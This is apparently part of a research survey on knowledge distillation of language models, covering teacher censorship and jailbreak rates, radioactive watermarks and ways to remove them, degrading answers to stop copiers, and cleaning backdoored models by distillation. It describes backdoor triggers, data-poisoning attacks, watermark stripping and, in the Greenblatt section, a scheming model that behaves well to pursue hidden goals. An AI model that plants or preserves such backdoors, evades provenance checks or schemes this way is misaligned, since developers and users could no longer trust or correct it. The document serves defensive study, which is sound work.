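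A developer might also not notice that a teacher has weak safeguards. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in 2025 that agents built on R1-0528, a later version of R1, were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the US models. NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. These figures are for teachers, and a student wouldn't necessarily share their weaknesses. A student trained on R1's answers to ordinary tasks would see few examples of how to resist an attack, so its safety would depend mainly on its original training and how much of that survived distillation.

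Western teachers can have political restrictions too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like R1, refused political prompts with little or no malicious intent. The study didn't test students distilled from these models. But the coverage argument applies to teachers from any country, so a developer who included many such prompts in a dataset generated by Llama would risk passing on its refusals.

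### Removing censorship before distillation

A developer can try to remove the censorship from a teacher before using it. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues tested it on their 10,030 prompts and found no censorship.

R1 1776 had further problems with accuracy. On 600 of the prompts, two AI judges compared its answers with those of the original R1, which had been made to reason before answering. They picked the original as more factual in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The percentages reflect the judges' preferences, not how often either model was wrong. Still, a student trained on R1 1776's answers could learn invented history in place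 of censored history.

Retraining may also suppress the censorship without erasing it. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The full-precision model refused none of the sensitive topics, but a copy quantised to 8 bits refused ten groups of them. Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and developers often use it to save memory. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the quantised one to customers, and it fixed the problem by April 2025. Someone who generated training data through that service before the fix could have collected censored answers from a model advertised as uncensored.

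Getting the original R1 to reason takes much less compute than retraining it, and it left only 215 of the 10,030 prompts censored. Most of those were refusals at the end of a full reasoning trace, which a filter could easily find. Cyberey and Evans instead intervened on the internal activations of R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. They found a vector associated with skipping the reasoning and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The model then explained why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject in China, so it had retained the knowledge.

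The strength of that push also affected the model's opinions. On Taiwan, it initially gave the Chinese government's position, then acknowledged that the question was complex under a moderate push, and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation under a stronger one. A developer who adjusts a teacher until it stops refusing may therefore replace one slant with another. For a general dataset, it may be simpler to use the censored model for technical questions and a different teacher for questions about politics and history.

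## Watermarks and other signals that providers plant in their outputs

Some companies plant hidden signals in the text their models write. One such signal is a watermark, a pattern in word choices that readers don't notice but anyone with the secret key can detect. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The models would use a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and built into Gemini.

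Watermarks provide a controlled test of whether a faint signal passes from teacher to student, because the provider knows exactly what it planted and can calculate how often the same pattern would appear by chance. Researchers call watermarked text radioactive if training on it leaves a detectable trace in the student.

### How a green-list watermark works

The best-known scheme is KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model generates each token, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary forms a "green list". The model then adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token. With a δ of 3, the odds of choosing a green token over a token outside the list rise about 20-fold. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

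To test a text, the provider rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, and each list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √( γ(1 − γ)T )

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 50 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If 80 are green, z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. A score that high would occur by chance in about one in two million unwatermarked texts.

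A student picks up the pattern only faintly, so detecting it takes far more text. If 26% of a student's tokens were green instead of 25%, the z-score would be 0.3 over 200 tokens and 7.3 over 100,000.

SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the source of randomness used to pick each token. In Gumbel-max, a related scheme, the provider's key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's normal probability. Averaged over all possible keys, every token appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark. But a provider keeps using the same key, so the model tends to pick the same tokens after the same few preceding tokens, and a student model can learn this pattern.

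### Detecting the trace in a student

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instruction examples with a KGW watermark. They mixed these with unwatermarked examples in different proportions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 student on each mixture.

With open access to the student, a tester can feed it watermarked text and check whether the tokens it predicts are green. With closed access, the tester sees only the student's answers, and counts only tokens that follow word sequences found in the teacher's watermarked text. The table shows the smallest watermarked share of the training data that the researchers detected, and the probability of getting such a strong result by chance. They didn't test shares between 0% and 1%.

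| Access to the student | Tester has the student's training text | Share detected | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Closed | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Closed | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the most realistic case for a provider that suspects a competitor. The closed tests scored about 600,000 tokens, which would take roughly 10,000 queries. They also needed strict rules against counting repeated sequences or text copied from the prompt. Without those rules, the test falsely detected the watermark in models that had never trained on watermarked text, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

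Watermarks also pass to students through reasoning traces. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gumbel-max, SynthID and its own scheme. All three watermarks were clearly detectable in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, even though it was trained only on traces that reached the correct answer. The tests used open access to the student and the traces it was trained on, which are the easiest conditions for detection.

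In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) improve the closed test. They calculate how the weights of a small clean model would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. They do the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and subtract the changes that ordinary models' text also produces. The suspect's result would be closer to the real key's than to any decoy's by chance 1 time in 1,000.

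At that threshold, the new test detected 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark depended on the shortest context tried, compared with 29% for Sander and colleagues' closed test. With the longest context, the new test detected 45% and the closed test 1.3%. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the maths they were trained on.

In the long-context tests, the new method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces had a watermark. This doesn't contradict the earlier detection at 10%, because Chang and colleagues' students trained on only 1,900 traces and their watermark, unlike KGW, didn't alter the teacher's probabilities.

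### Why a watermark survives when a rare trigger doesn't

A watermark affects nearly every sentence, so a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts contain thousands of examples of it. The same data usually contains no examples of a backdoor that has a rare trigger.

A student learns the parts of a watermark that appear often in its training data. Each sequence of preceding tokens acts as a small trigger for its own green list, the set of tokens the watermark favours next. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Llama student trained on 200,000 watermarked answers learned the rules for common sequences, but almost nothing about sequences that each made up less than 1 in 20,000 of those in its data.

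When the lists depend on more preceding tokens, each sequence of those tokens is rarer. For KGW, a test on a million of the student's tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵³⁷ with one preceding token and 10⁻²³ with two. With three, the p-value was 0.14, so the test found no evidence of a watermark.

In a dataset of 14 million tokens, like the one Sander and colleagues used, a sequence that occurs once every 20,000 tokens would appear about 700 times. Sumit and colleagues used only 150 triggered examples to teach some students to refuse. A watermark probably needs more repetition because it only nudges the choice of the next word, while every poisoned example contains the whole payload.

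Radioactivity, the trace that watermarked text leaves in a student trained on it, shows that students can learn very faint patterns from text alone if those patterns appear often enough in responses to ordinary prompts. It doesn't show that text passes on a dormant backdoor, because a watermark is active all the time. The trace may also be far too weak for a user to notice, whereas a backdoor has to produce a refusal, a command or some other complete behaviour. A provider can use a positive test to infer that a student learned from its text, but not whether the student also acquired a backdoor.

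Watermarks aren't a reliable guide to whether a student has picked up hidden preferences either. Feng and colleagues found that small LoRA adapters were especially good at passing on a preference for cats, but small adapters are bad at passing on watermarks. Chang and colleagues detected the watermark in 16% of students with rank-16 adapters and 100% of those with rank-512 adapters. A likely reason is that a preference needs one consistent change to the model, while a watermark consists of many separate rules about which words follow which.

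### Removing and copying the trace

Pan and colleagues tried three ways to remove an inherited watermark. The first two paraphrased the training data, one with an ordinary paraphrasing model and the other with a model adjusted to avoid the words that the watermark favoured. The third left the data unchanged and corrected the student's probabilities as it wrote. To estimate which words the watermark favoured, they compared the student before and after training and looked for words that had become more likely after the same short sequence in many contexts.

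The table shows results for KGW with one preceding token. The quality score is out of 10 and comes from MT-Bench, a conversation test. The student scored 2.64 before distillation.

| Removal method | Probability by chance, 30,000 tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction while writing | 0.012 | 4.02 |

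Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that a weak trace of the watermark survives correction, although they conclude that correction and targeted paraphrasing both remove it thoroughly. After correction, the p-value for detecting the watermark fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000, as it would if a trace remained. If that trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a z-score of about 4, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

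Mixing data from several providers also hides the trace. When two teachers used KGW with opposite keys, their watermarks almost cancelled out.

Further training can hide a watermark without erasing it. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their distilled students again on clean reasoning traces. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models, their closed test then detected only 3% of the students, but an open test using the original training traces still detected 92%. Reinforcement learning and mild compression barely affected detection. So a developer can't assume that an inherited pattern has gone from a student's weights just because the student's answers show no sign of it.

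Some researchers want students to inherit watermarks, so that open-weight models will mark their own text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that students can learn to do this, although fine-tuning on normal text can remove the ability. In *MarkTune* (2025), logit distillation passed most of a watermark to a student of the same size, and the detection rate fell from 98% in the teacher to 92% in the student. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students acquired a watermark from a model's scores alone, without any of the teacher's text, much as students can acquire a judge's preferences.

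An inherited watermark can also mislead investigators. *DITTO* (2025) describes how an attacker could extract the watermark from a student and use it to make another model's text look like the teacher's. Finding a watermark in a text therefore suggests where the text came from but doesn't prove it.

### Answers altered to spoil copying

Providers can use watermarks to detect copying only after it has happened, so they are also looking for ways to prevent it. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024. One of their three main recommendations is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts".

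The evidence that this works is weak. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a Qwen3-14B teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on each version. The table shows some of the results, with the accuracy that the teacher's own users would get in the last column.

| Change to the answers | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, maths |
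|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers cut to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that did much damage to the student, and it also ruined the teacher's accuracy at maths. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer, so either the deletion also lost many correct answers or the teacher had to answer without working the problem out. In both cases the student would have trained on mostly wrong answers, so its low score may not be due to the missing reasoning. A service that reasons in private and then shows the right answer would harm its users much less. It might also protect the provider less, since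 Chang and colleagues cite work in which copiers rebuilt useful reasoning traces from answers and short summaries.

Paraphrasing caused no clear loss of quality in Jiang's student models, so the lower quality in Pan and colleagues' tests may have come from their paraphrasing model. All of Jiang's results come from one pair of related models. Jiang also compares each student with one trained on unaltered answers, which doesn't show how much either student learned from the teacher.

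Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, changed the teacher itself. They used reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems correctly while writing text that a small model would find unlikely. If π is the teacher in training, π₀ is the original teacher and π(C) is a small model that stands in for the student, the aim is:

maximise over π the average of task reward − β · KL(π, π₀) + η · KL(π, π(C))

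A positive η moves the teacher away from the small model, while a negative η makes it a better teacher by moving it closer. The table shows accuracy on fairly hard maths problems with a positive η.

| Model | Gemma 3 (12B to 4B) | Qwen3 (8B to 1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Altered teacher | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Student of the original teacher | 49.5% | 50.2% |
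| Student of the altered teacher | 16.5% | 21.5% |

Students of the altered teachers invented facts, repeated themselves, and abandoned correct answers they had already reached. A developer would not detect such a teacher from benchmarks, because it scores slightly better than the original. As with SCAR, the problem appears only in the student, but a collapse in accuracy is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

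It is unclear why the method works so well. In Qwen, the KL divergence between student and teacher hardly changed. The altered teachers differed more clearly in giving a student's wrong solution a higher probability than its correct one more often. The main tests also let students learn from the teacher's probabilities, which a copier who sees only text doesn't have. Li, Tan and colleagues argue in *DOGe* that defences designed for logit distillation fail against such copiers.

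Altering answers only for suspected copiers would spare most users, but the provider has to identify copiers correctly. The advisory suggests watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, but an honest company generating a dataset might do the same. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers.

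Those customers could unknowingly train a student on deliberately degraded answers, or publish the answers as a dataset for others to use. The intended targets may be better prepared. According to the advisory, the companies it accuses already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

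## Distillation as a way to clean a backdoored model

A developer who has downloaded a useful but suspect model wants a student with the model's skill but not any backdoor it may have. Text distillation could work as a cleaning method because it usually doesn't pass on a dormant backdoor.

The most careful version of the plan gives an attacker very few ways to pass on a backdoor. The developer writes the prompts, so that nobody else can slip triggers into them, and collects only the suspect model's text, not its probabilities. The developer then filters the answers and uses them to train a student model that comes from a trusted source and has never contained any of the suspect model's weights. The training data includes thousands of examples of the skill and none of the triggered behaviour. The developer doesn't have to find the trigger, guess the payload or even establish that a backdoor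 exists.

Two experiments described earlier support using distillation to clean a backdoored model, although neither was designed to test it. In De Muri and colleagues' experiment, six older backdoors barely passed to the student models. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, student text models picked up one teacher's exam skill but not another teacher's planted refusals.

Most published cleaning methods depart from this plan, either by reusing the suspect model's weights or by copying more than its visible answers.

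### The suspect model as teacher

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, came close to the plan with image classifiers. Their student S learns from the suspect teacher T by matching its probabilities on clean images x, which need no labels:

minimise the average of KL(T(x), S(x))

The student starts as a copy of the suspect model in which the researchers replaced about a fifth of the weights with random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in some of the later ones. Some damage of this kind is necessary because an exact copy would already give the same outputs as its teacher, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. The random weights disrupt both the skill and the backdoor, and training on clean images mostly rebuilds the skill.

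Distillation with 2,500 images cut the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 3.7%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On a traffic-sign dataset, attack success fell from 97.5% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers also cleaned the CIFAR-10 models with images from other sources.

| Images used for cleaning | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Accuracy |
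|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 9.9% | 91.6% |
| Traffic signs | 18.0% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3% | 61.8% | 91.1% |
| A more varied ImageNet sample | 9.7% | 22.6% | 92.0% |

The averages hide some cases where the backdoor survived distillation. The attack that survived on the traffic signs uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, and the researchers suspect that the signs' simple shapes activate it. The one that survived on Tiny-ImageNet uses faint noise. For three of the attacks, adding more outside images sometimes made the backdoor more likely to survive, possibly because some internet images contain similar noise. A query that looks clean to a developer can therefore still partly activate a backdoor. In text, a related topic or a similar phrase might do the same.

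Pang and colleagues also trained students on only the teacher's top answer for each image, which is the closest equivalent of text distillation. Average attack success was 2.8% and accuracy was 90.5%, about one point lower than when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Attack success changed little, but these attacks were not designed to survive distillation.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, chose attacks that do survive. Their method, RobustKD, trains a smaller student to match the suspect model's internal features, which makes it a white-box method. They noticed that these features vary more in backdoored models than in clean ones, typically by at least 30%. RobustKD therefore adds a correction p, scaled by a number m, to the teacher's features F before the student copies them:

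F′ = F + m · p

It chooses the correction to make this loss small, where y is the image's correct label, B is the layer that turns features into a classification, and Var is the variance:

CE(B(F′), y) + Var(F′)

The first term preserves the skill, and the second removes the unusual variation. The method needs clean images with labels.

Across four image datasets, students trained with ordinary feature matching had attack success rates of 49% to 96%. RobustKD reduced these to between 0.7% and 10.5% but lowered accuracy by roughly 1 to 6 points. When the attacker also trained the teacher to keep its feature variance low, the backdoor worked on 13% to 19% of triggered images.

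These results probably overstate how well RobustKD would work in practice. Its published procedure measures the student's attack success rate while choosing m, and stops when that rate settles. A developer can't measure that rate without already having the trigger.

### The suspect model as student

Other methods use distillation to correct the suspect model itself. In Li, Lyu and colleagues' *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), the teacher is a copy of the suspect model that the developer has fine-tuned on a small set of clean, labelled images. The original suspect model is the student. For each layer l, the method adds up the squared activations at every point of the image and scales the resulting map, a, to length 1. The student then minimises:

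CE(S(x), y) + β · Σₗ ‖ a(Tₗ) − a(Sₗ) ‖

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second makes the student respond to the same parts of an image as the teacher. With 5% of the training data, the method cut the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate only to 37.4%.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) did not find that advantage in a much larger comparison, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They ran 122,236 experiments on 16 cleaning methods, using eight attacks and four types of network. Neural Attention Distillation performed about as well as plain fine-tuning, and its effect on accuracy was less predictable. Part of the difference may be due to the amount of data, since they allowed at most 100 images per class (1,000 in total for CIFAR-10), whereas the original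 test used 2,500. They did not test Pang and colleagues' method because a fair trial would have required several extra datasets.

A teacher made from the suspect model may also keep part of the backdoor. *NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2024) uses this kind of teacher but alters some images to provoke backdoor-like behaviour in the student, so that training can correct it directly.

A developer can avoid a contaminated teacher by using a small model from a trusted source. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, fully fine-tuned a small BERT model on clean, labelled text and used it to correct poisoned language models such as Llama 3. Their method, W2SDefense, updates only a small set of weights in the large model, and its loss has three parts:

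α · CE(S(x), y) + β · KL(T(x), S(x)) + γ · average of ‖ h(S) − h(T) ‖²

Here h is a model's final internal representation of the text. An extra layer in the teacher makes the two representations the same size.

On film reviews with a rare-string trigger, attack success in Llama 3 was 99.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and 2.2% with W2SDefense. Accuracy stayed at about 96%. The defense was less effective on news classification with a sentence-structure trigger, leaving attack success at 37.6% in Llama 3 and 46.8% in Vicuna. In a summary-writing test, it cut attack success from 95.6% to 0.2%.

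The researchers then removed parts of the loss to find out which mattered. The table shows attack success on film reviews when the trigger was a whole sentence.

| Parts of the loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and teacher's representations | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
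| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Training the suspect model to match a clean teacher's probabilities removed little of the backdoor by itself. The suspect model already classified clean reviews correctly, so this part of the loss changed the model little. Matching the teacher's representations caused a larger internal change, which removed most of the backdoor.

W2SDefense needs a clean teacher that already knows the task. If the task is sorting reviews, a developer who has such a teacher might use it instead of the suspect model. For open-ended conversation or difficult programming, a small teacher is unlikely to have the skills that made the developer want the suspect model.

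### When more training only hides a backdoor

Training data that lacks the trigger helps a developer who trains a separate student. It hinders a developer who trains the suspect model further, because the data contains no examples that correct the model's backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration that backdoors can survive standard safety training. The researchers first trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The backdoors remained after fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

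Attempts in 2026 to repeat this had mixed results. Researchers planted a similar backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, which made them repeat a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful and harmless answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the backdoor training used answers that a model had written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

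| Backdoored model | Ordinary safe answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, reasoning removed, Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| 70B, no reasoning, Adam | Backdoor survived | Stopped it |
| 70B, reasoning removed, SOAP | Backdoor survived | Stopped it |
| 8B, reasoning removed, Adam | Backdoor survived | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B, no reasoning, Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |

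Pirate training may have worked because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But it made the models worse at other tasks, and the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In several runs that used ordinary safe answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The backdoor had evidently remained in the weights even when it no longer affected the answers.

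The training settings mattered too. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The researchers also removed the backdoors from three models that others had made, by training them on ordinary safe answers. Whether further training works therefore depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor, which a developer usually doesn't know.

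### What a student with new weights leaves behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed directly that two models can behave alike while one keeps a hidden ability. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to match the same probabilities.

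The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. The model that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so copying outputs had not given it any hidden knowledge of the language. An arithmetic experiment, in which the abilities to remove were multiplication and division, had the same result.

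In practice, developers don't have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues used existing unlearning methods to suppress the ability in a teacher, then distilled that teacher into a student with random weights. The student relearned the ability much more slowly than the teacher. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning method had worked poorly, as one method did in the arithmetic test.

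Training a language model from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried a cheaper student. Their method, UNDO, shrinks every weight in the suppressed model θ and adds random noise N:

new weights = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

With an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. Distillation from the undamaged teacher then repairs the student. A larger α made the unwanted ability harder to recover but required more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

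UNDO worked less well on a ready-made model. When the researchers used it to remove dangerous biological and cyber knowledge from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell by about 5 points. Some other methods offered a similar balance between safety and performance. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little training, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the model's original data.

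Lee and colleagues removed abilities rather than backdoors. A dormant backdoor should be easier to remove through distillation in one respect, because it already doesn't show in the teacher's outputs on clean prompts, so the teacher needs no unlearning first. But their results also suggest that a partly randomised student, such as Pang and colleagues', could keep remnants of a backdoor that later training might revive.

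Starting a student language model from a trusted base model is usually more practical than starting from random weights. The base model has already learned the language and many facts, so the student needs to learn only the missing skill from the suspect teacher.

### Distilling away misalignment

Ryan Greenblatt's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (Redwood Research, 2025) extends the idea to models that may have developed bad aims on their own. Greenblatt considers a powerful model that might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well so that it can pursue hidden goals later. A developer would train a weaker, trusted model to imitate the powerful model's work.

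Greenblatt's main argument is that distillation gives the developer more control over the training data. Suppose a model became capable through reinforcement learning on tasks where it often cheated its graders, and the cheating led it to scheme. The developer may have been unable to remove those tasks because the model learned useful skills from them. Once the strong model exists, the developer can choose new tasks on which it demonstrates those skills honestly, discard any remaining examples of cheating, and train the student on the rest. Copying skills that came from reinforcement learning costs far less than the original training, so the developer can try several versions.

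He also suggests that the student might imitate a mixture of possible agents instead of becoming one consistent schemer. Some of those agents would use worse strategies, which could make bad behaviour easier to catch. He calls this hope more speculative, and it would fail if the student learned to predict exactly how the original model behaves in new situations.

Greenblatt has several doubts about the plan as a whole. The strong model's work might contain sabotage too subtle for filters or people to detect. Its harmless-looking answers might carry enough information for the student to develop the same internal structure, including the bad aims. Or training might tend to produce scheming in any sufficiently capable model, in which case a new student would scheme too. He rates distillation techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

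Subliminal learning makes the second doubt more serious. In one of Greenblatt's central examples, the student is the strong model's own base model, chosen because it is inexpensive to train and probably not a schemer. But hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. A trusted model from another family would be safer in this respect, though it might need more training to acquire the skill.

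Greenblatt excludes methods that copy a model's internal features or weights because he thinks they lose many of the safety benefits. His proposal would therefore exclude both RobustKD and the partly randomised student used by Pang and colleagues.

### A repair that starts with the trigger

If a developer can find the trigger, distillation can remove the backdoor without a separate clean model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) introduces such a method, UNMASK, for language models that fill in many blanks at once instead of writing from left to right.

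UNMASK first gives every word or word fragment in a prompt a suspicion score. It hides the word and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes, which is the word's influence. It also compares the probability of the word when the model sees the rest of the prompt, c, with its probability when the whole prompt is hidden, m:

suspicion = influence · m / (m + c)

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1% without context. If the rest of the prompt makes it 100 times as likely, the fraction is about 0.01, so the score is low even if the word strongly affects the answer. If the rest of the prompt makes it 100 times less likely, the fraction is about 0.99. A trigger tends to score highly because it controls the answer but doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

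UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger while flagging 5% of clean ones, and it almost always located the trigger. To remove the backdoor, the compromised model learns to match the predictions that a frozen copy of itself makes on 512 clean prompts. The trigger must play a part in this step, presumably by appearing in the prompts given to the model being trained, because otherwise the model would already agree with its frozen copy. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1% across two attacks and four models.

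UNMASK solves a different problem from the original plan. It can locate a trigger only if the trigger appears in a prompt, and a developer who has just downloaded a model may have no such prompts to examine. It is therefore more useful for repairing a model already in service. Its scores also require a model that can fill a blank anywhere in a prompt, which ordinary chat models can't do.

### Where the cleaning plan breaks down

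Mansurov and colleagues found that logits can pass on a refusal that text does not, so training the student on the suspect model's probabilities loses much of the protection distillation is meant to provide. W2SDefense can use a rich training signal with much less risk because its teacher is trusted.

Public prompts are another weakness, because an attacker can build a trigger such as T-MTB from words that are common in them. Private prompts help, but they may share many of those words, so they are best combined with text-only training. Some prompts may also contain the whole trigger by chance, so the developer should search the answers for signs of a payload.

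Testing the teacher is not enough either, because an attack like SCAR shows up only in the student.

Distillation can't clean a model whose payload appears in answers to ordinary questions, as it does after a Virus Infection Attack. Filtering may remove obvious repeated sentences, but the preferences planted by Phantom Transfer survived every filter tested. Switching to a different teacher is a better remedy for this kind of poison than training the student more carefully.

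Finally, the student should not share the teacher's weights. A student that starts as a copy of the suspect model already contains the backdoor, and clean text provides little training signal to remove it. Even a clean student from the same base model can occasionally pick up a backdoor from unrelated text, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Choosing a student from another model family reduces this risk, but preferences can still pass through the meaning of the text.

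### What to measure

The attack success rate is the obvious measure of whether cleaning worked, but it is usually unavailable. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this rate or adjust the cleaning method to reduce it.

A developer can work around this problem by planting several known backdoors in a copy of the suspect model, using rare strings, common words and topics as triggers, and cleaning the copy exactly as they plan to clean the original. They can then compare how often the payload appears with the trigger, without it, and with control strings. This would show whether the process blocks those types of backdoor, though an attacker may have used another type. The test needs a large sample, because even if none of 300 triggered prompts produces the payload, the true rate could still be about 1%, which may be too high for an agent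 that runs commands.

The developer should also check whether the cleaned model answers triggered prompts correctly. Dunnett and colleagues measured this separately, because a cleaned model may stop producing the payload and still give a wrong answer. Even their two best methods often failed to restore the correct answer.

A low payload rate can mean that the backdoor is gone or only that it is hidden. Lee and colleagues' relearning test could help tell which. The developer would fine-tune the cleaned model and a model that never had the test backdoor on the same few triggered examples. If the cleaned model picks up the behaviour much faster than the other model, some of the backdoor is still in its weights. Repeating the payload tests after further ordinary training would also catch a backdoor that returns, as some did in the Llama experiments.

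The best way to check for poisoned behaviour that needs no trigger is to train a second student on a trusted teacher's answers to the same prompts and compare the two students. If the suspect teacher's student recommends a product or refuses a topic far more often, the suspect teacher is probably the source. The comparison also shows how much skill the suspect teacher added. If the two students perform equally well, the developer can use the trusted teacher's student and does not need to clean the suspect model.

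## Trust in openly shared synthetic datasets

Developers who download a finished dataset can't inspect the teacher, choose the prompts or decide what the filters keep.

### How one dataset becomes another

A generated dataset often passes through several hands. A teacher writes the answers, a publisher filters and uploads them, and other developers merge them into larger mixtures. Models trained on those mixtures can then write the next dataset. The maths data behind a family of open models called OpenThinker shows how this works:

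1. NuminaMath-CoT collected about 860,000 maths problems from school exercises, competitions, an online forum and synthetic sources. A language model rewrote the solutions as step-by-step reasoning.
2. OpenThoughts-114k took maths questions from that collection and added reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1.
3. OpenR1-Math-220k took problems from a later version of NuminaMath and also used traces by DeepSeek-R1. Its publishers checked the answers with a program and, for some examples, a Llama model acting as a judge.
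4. OpenThoughts2-1M combined both datasets with new maths and code examples. *OpenThoughts* (2026) reports that OpenThinker2-32B, which trained on this mixture, matched DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student of R1 on standard reasoning tests.

A bad problem in NuminaMath could therefore enter the final mixture by two routes. Merging the datasets also did little to diversify the teachers, since R1 generated the traces in both. The public record stops at R1 because DeepSeek has not released R1's training data. If a publisher also doesn't release the examples its filters rejected, nobody downstream can check whether a judge favoured a particular opinion.

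Chaudhari and colleagues list monthly downloads of popular reasoning datasets in their paper on Thought-Transfer, the attack that hides a payload in reasoning traces. In 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, listed higher figures for two of them.

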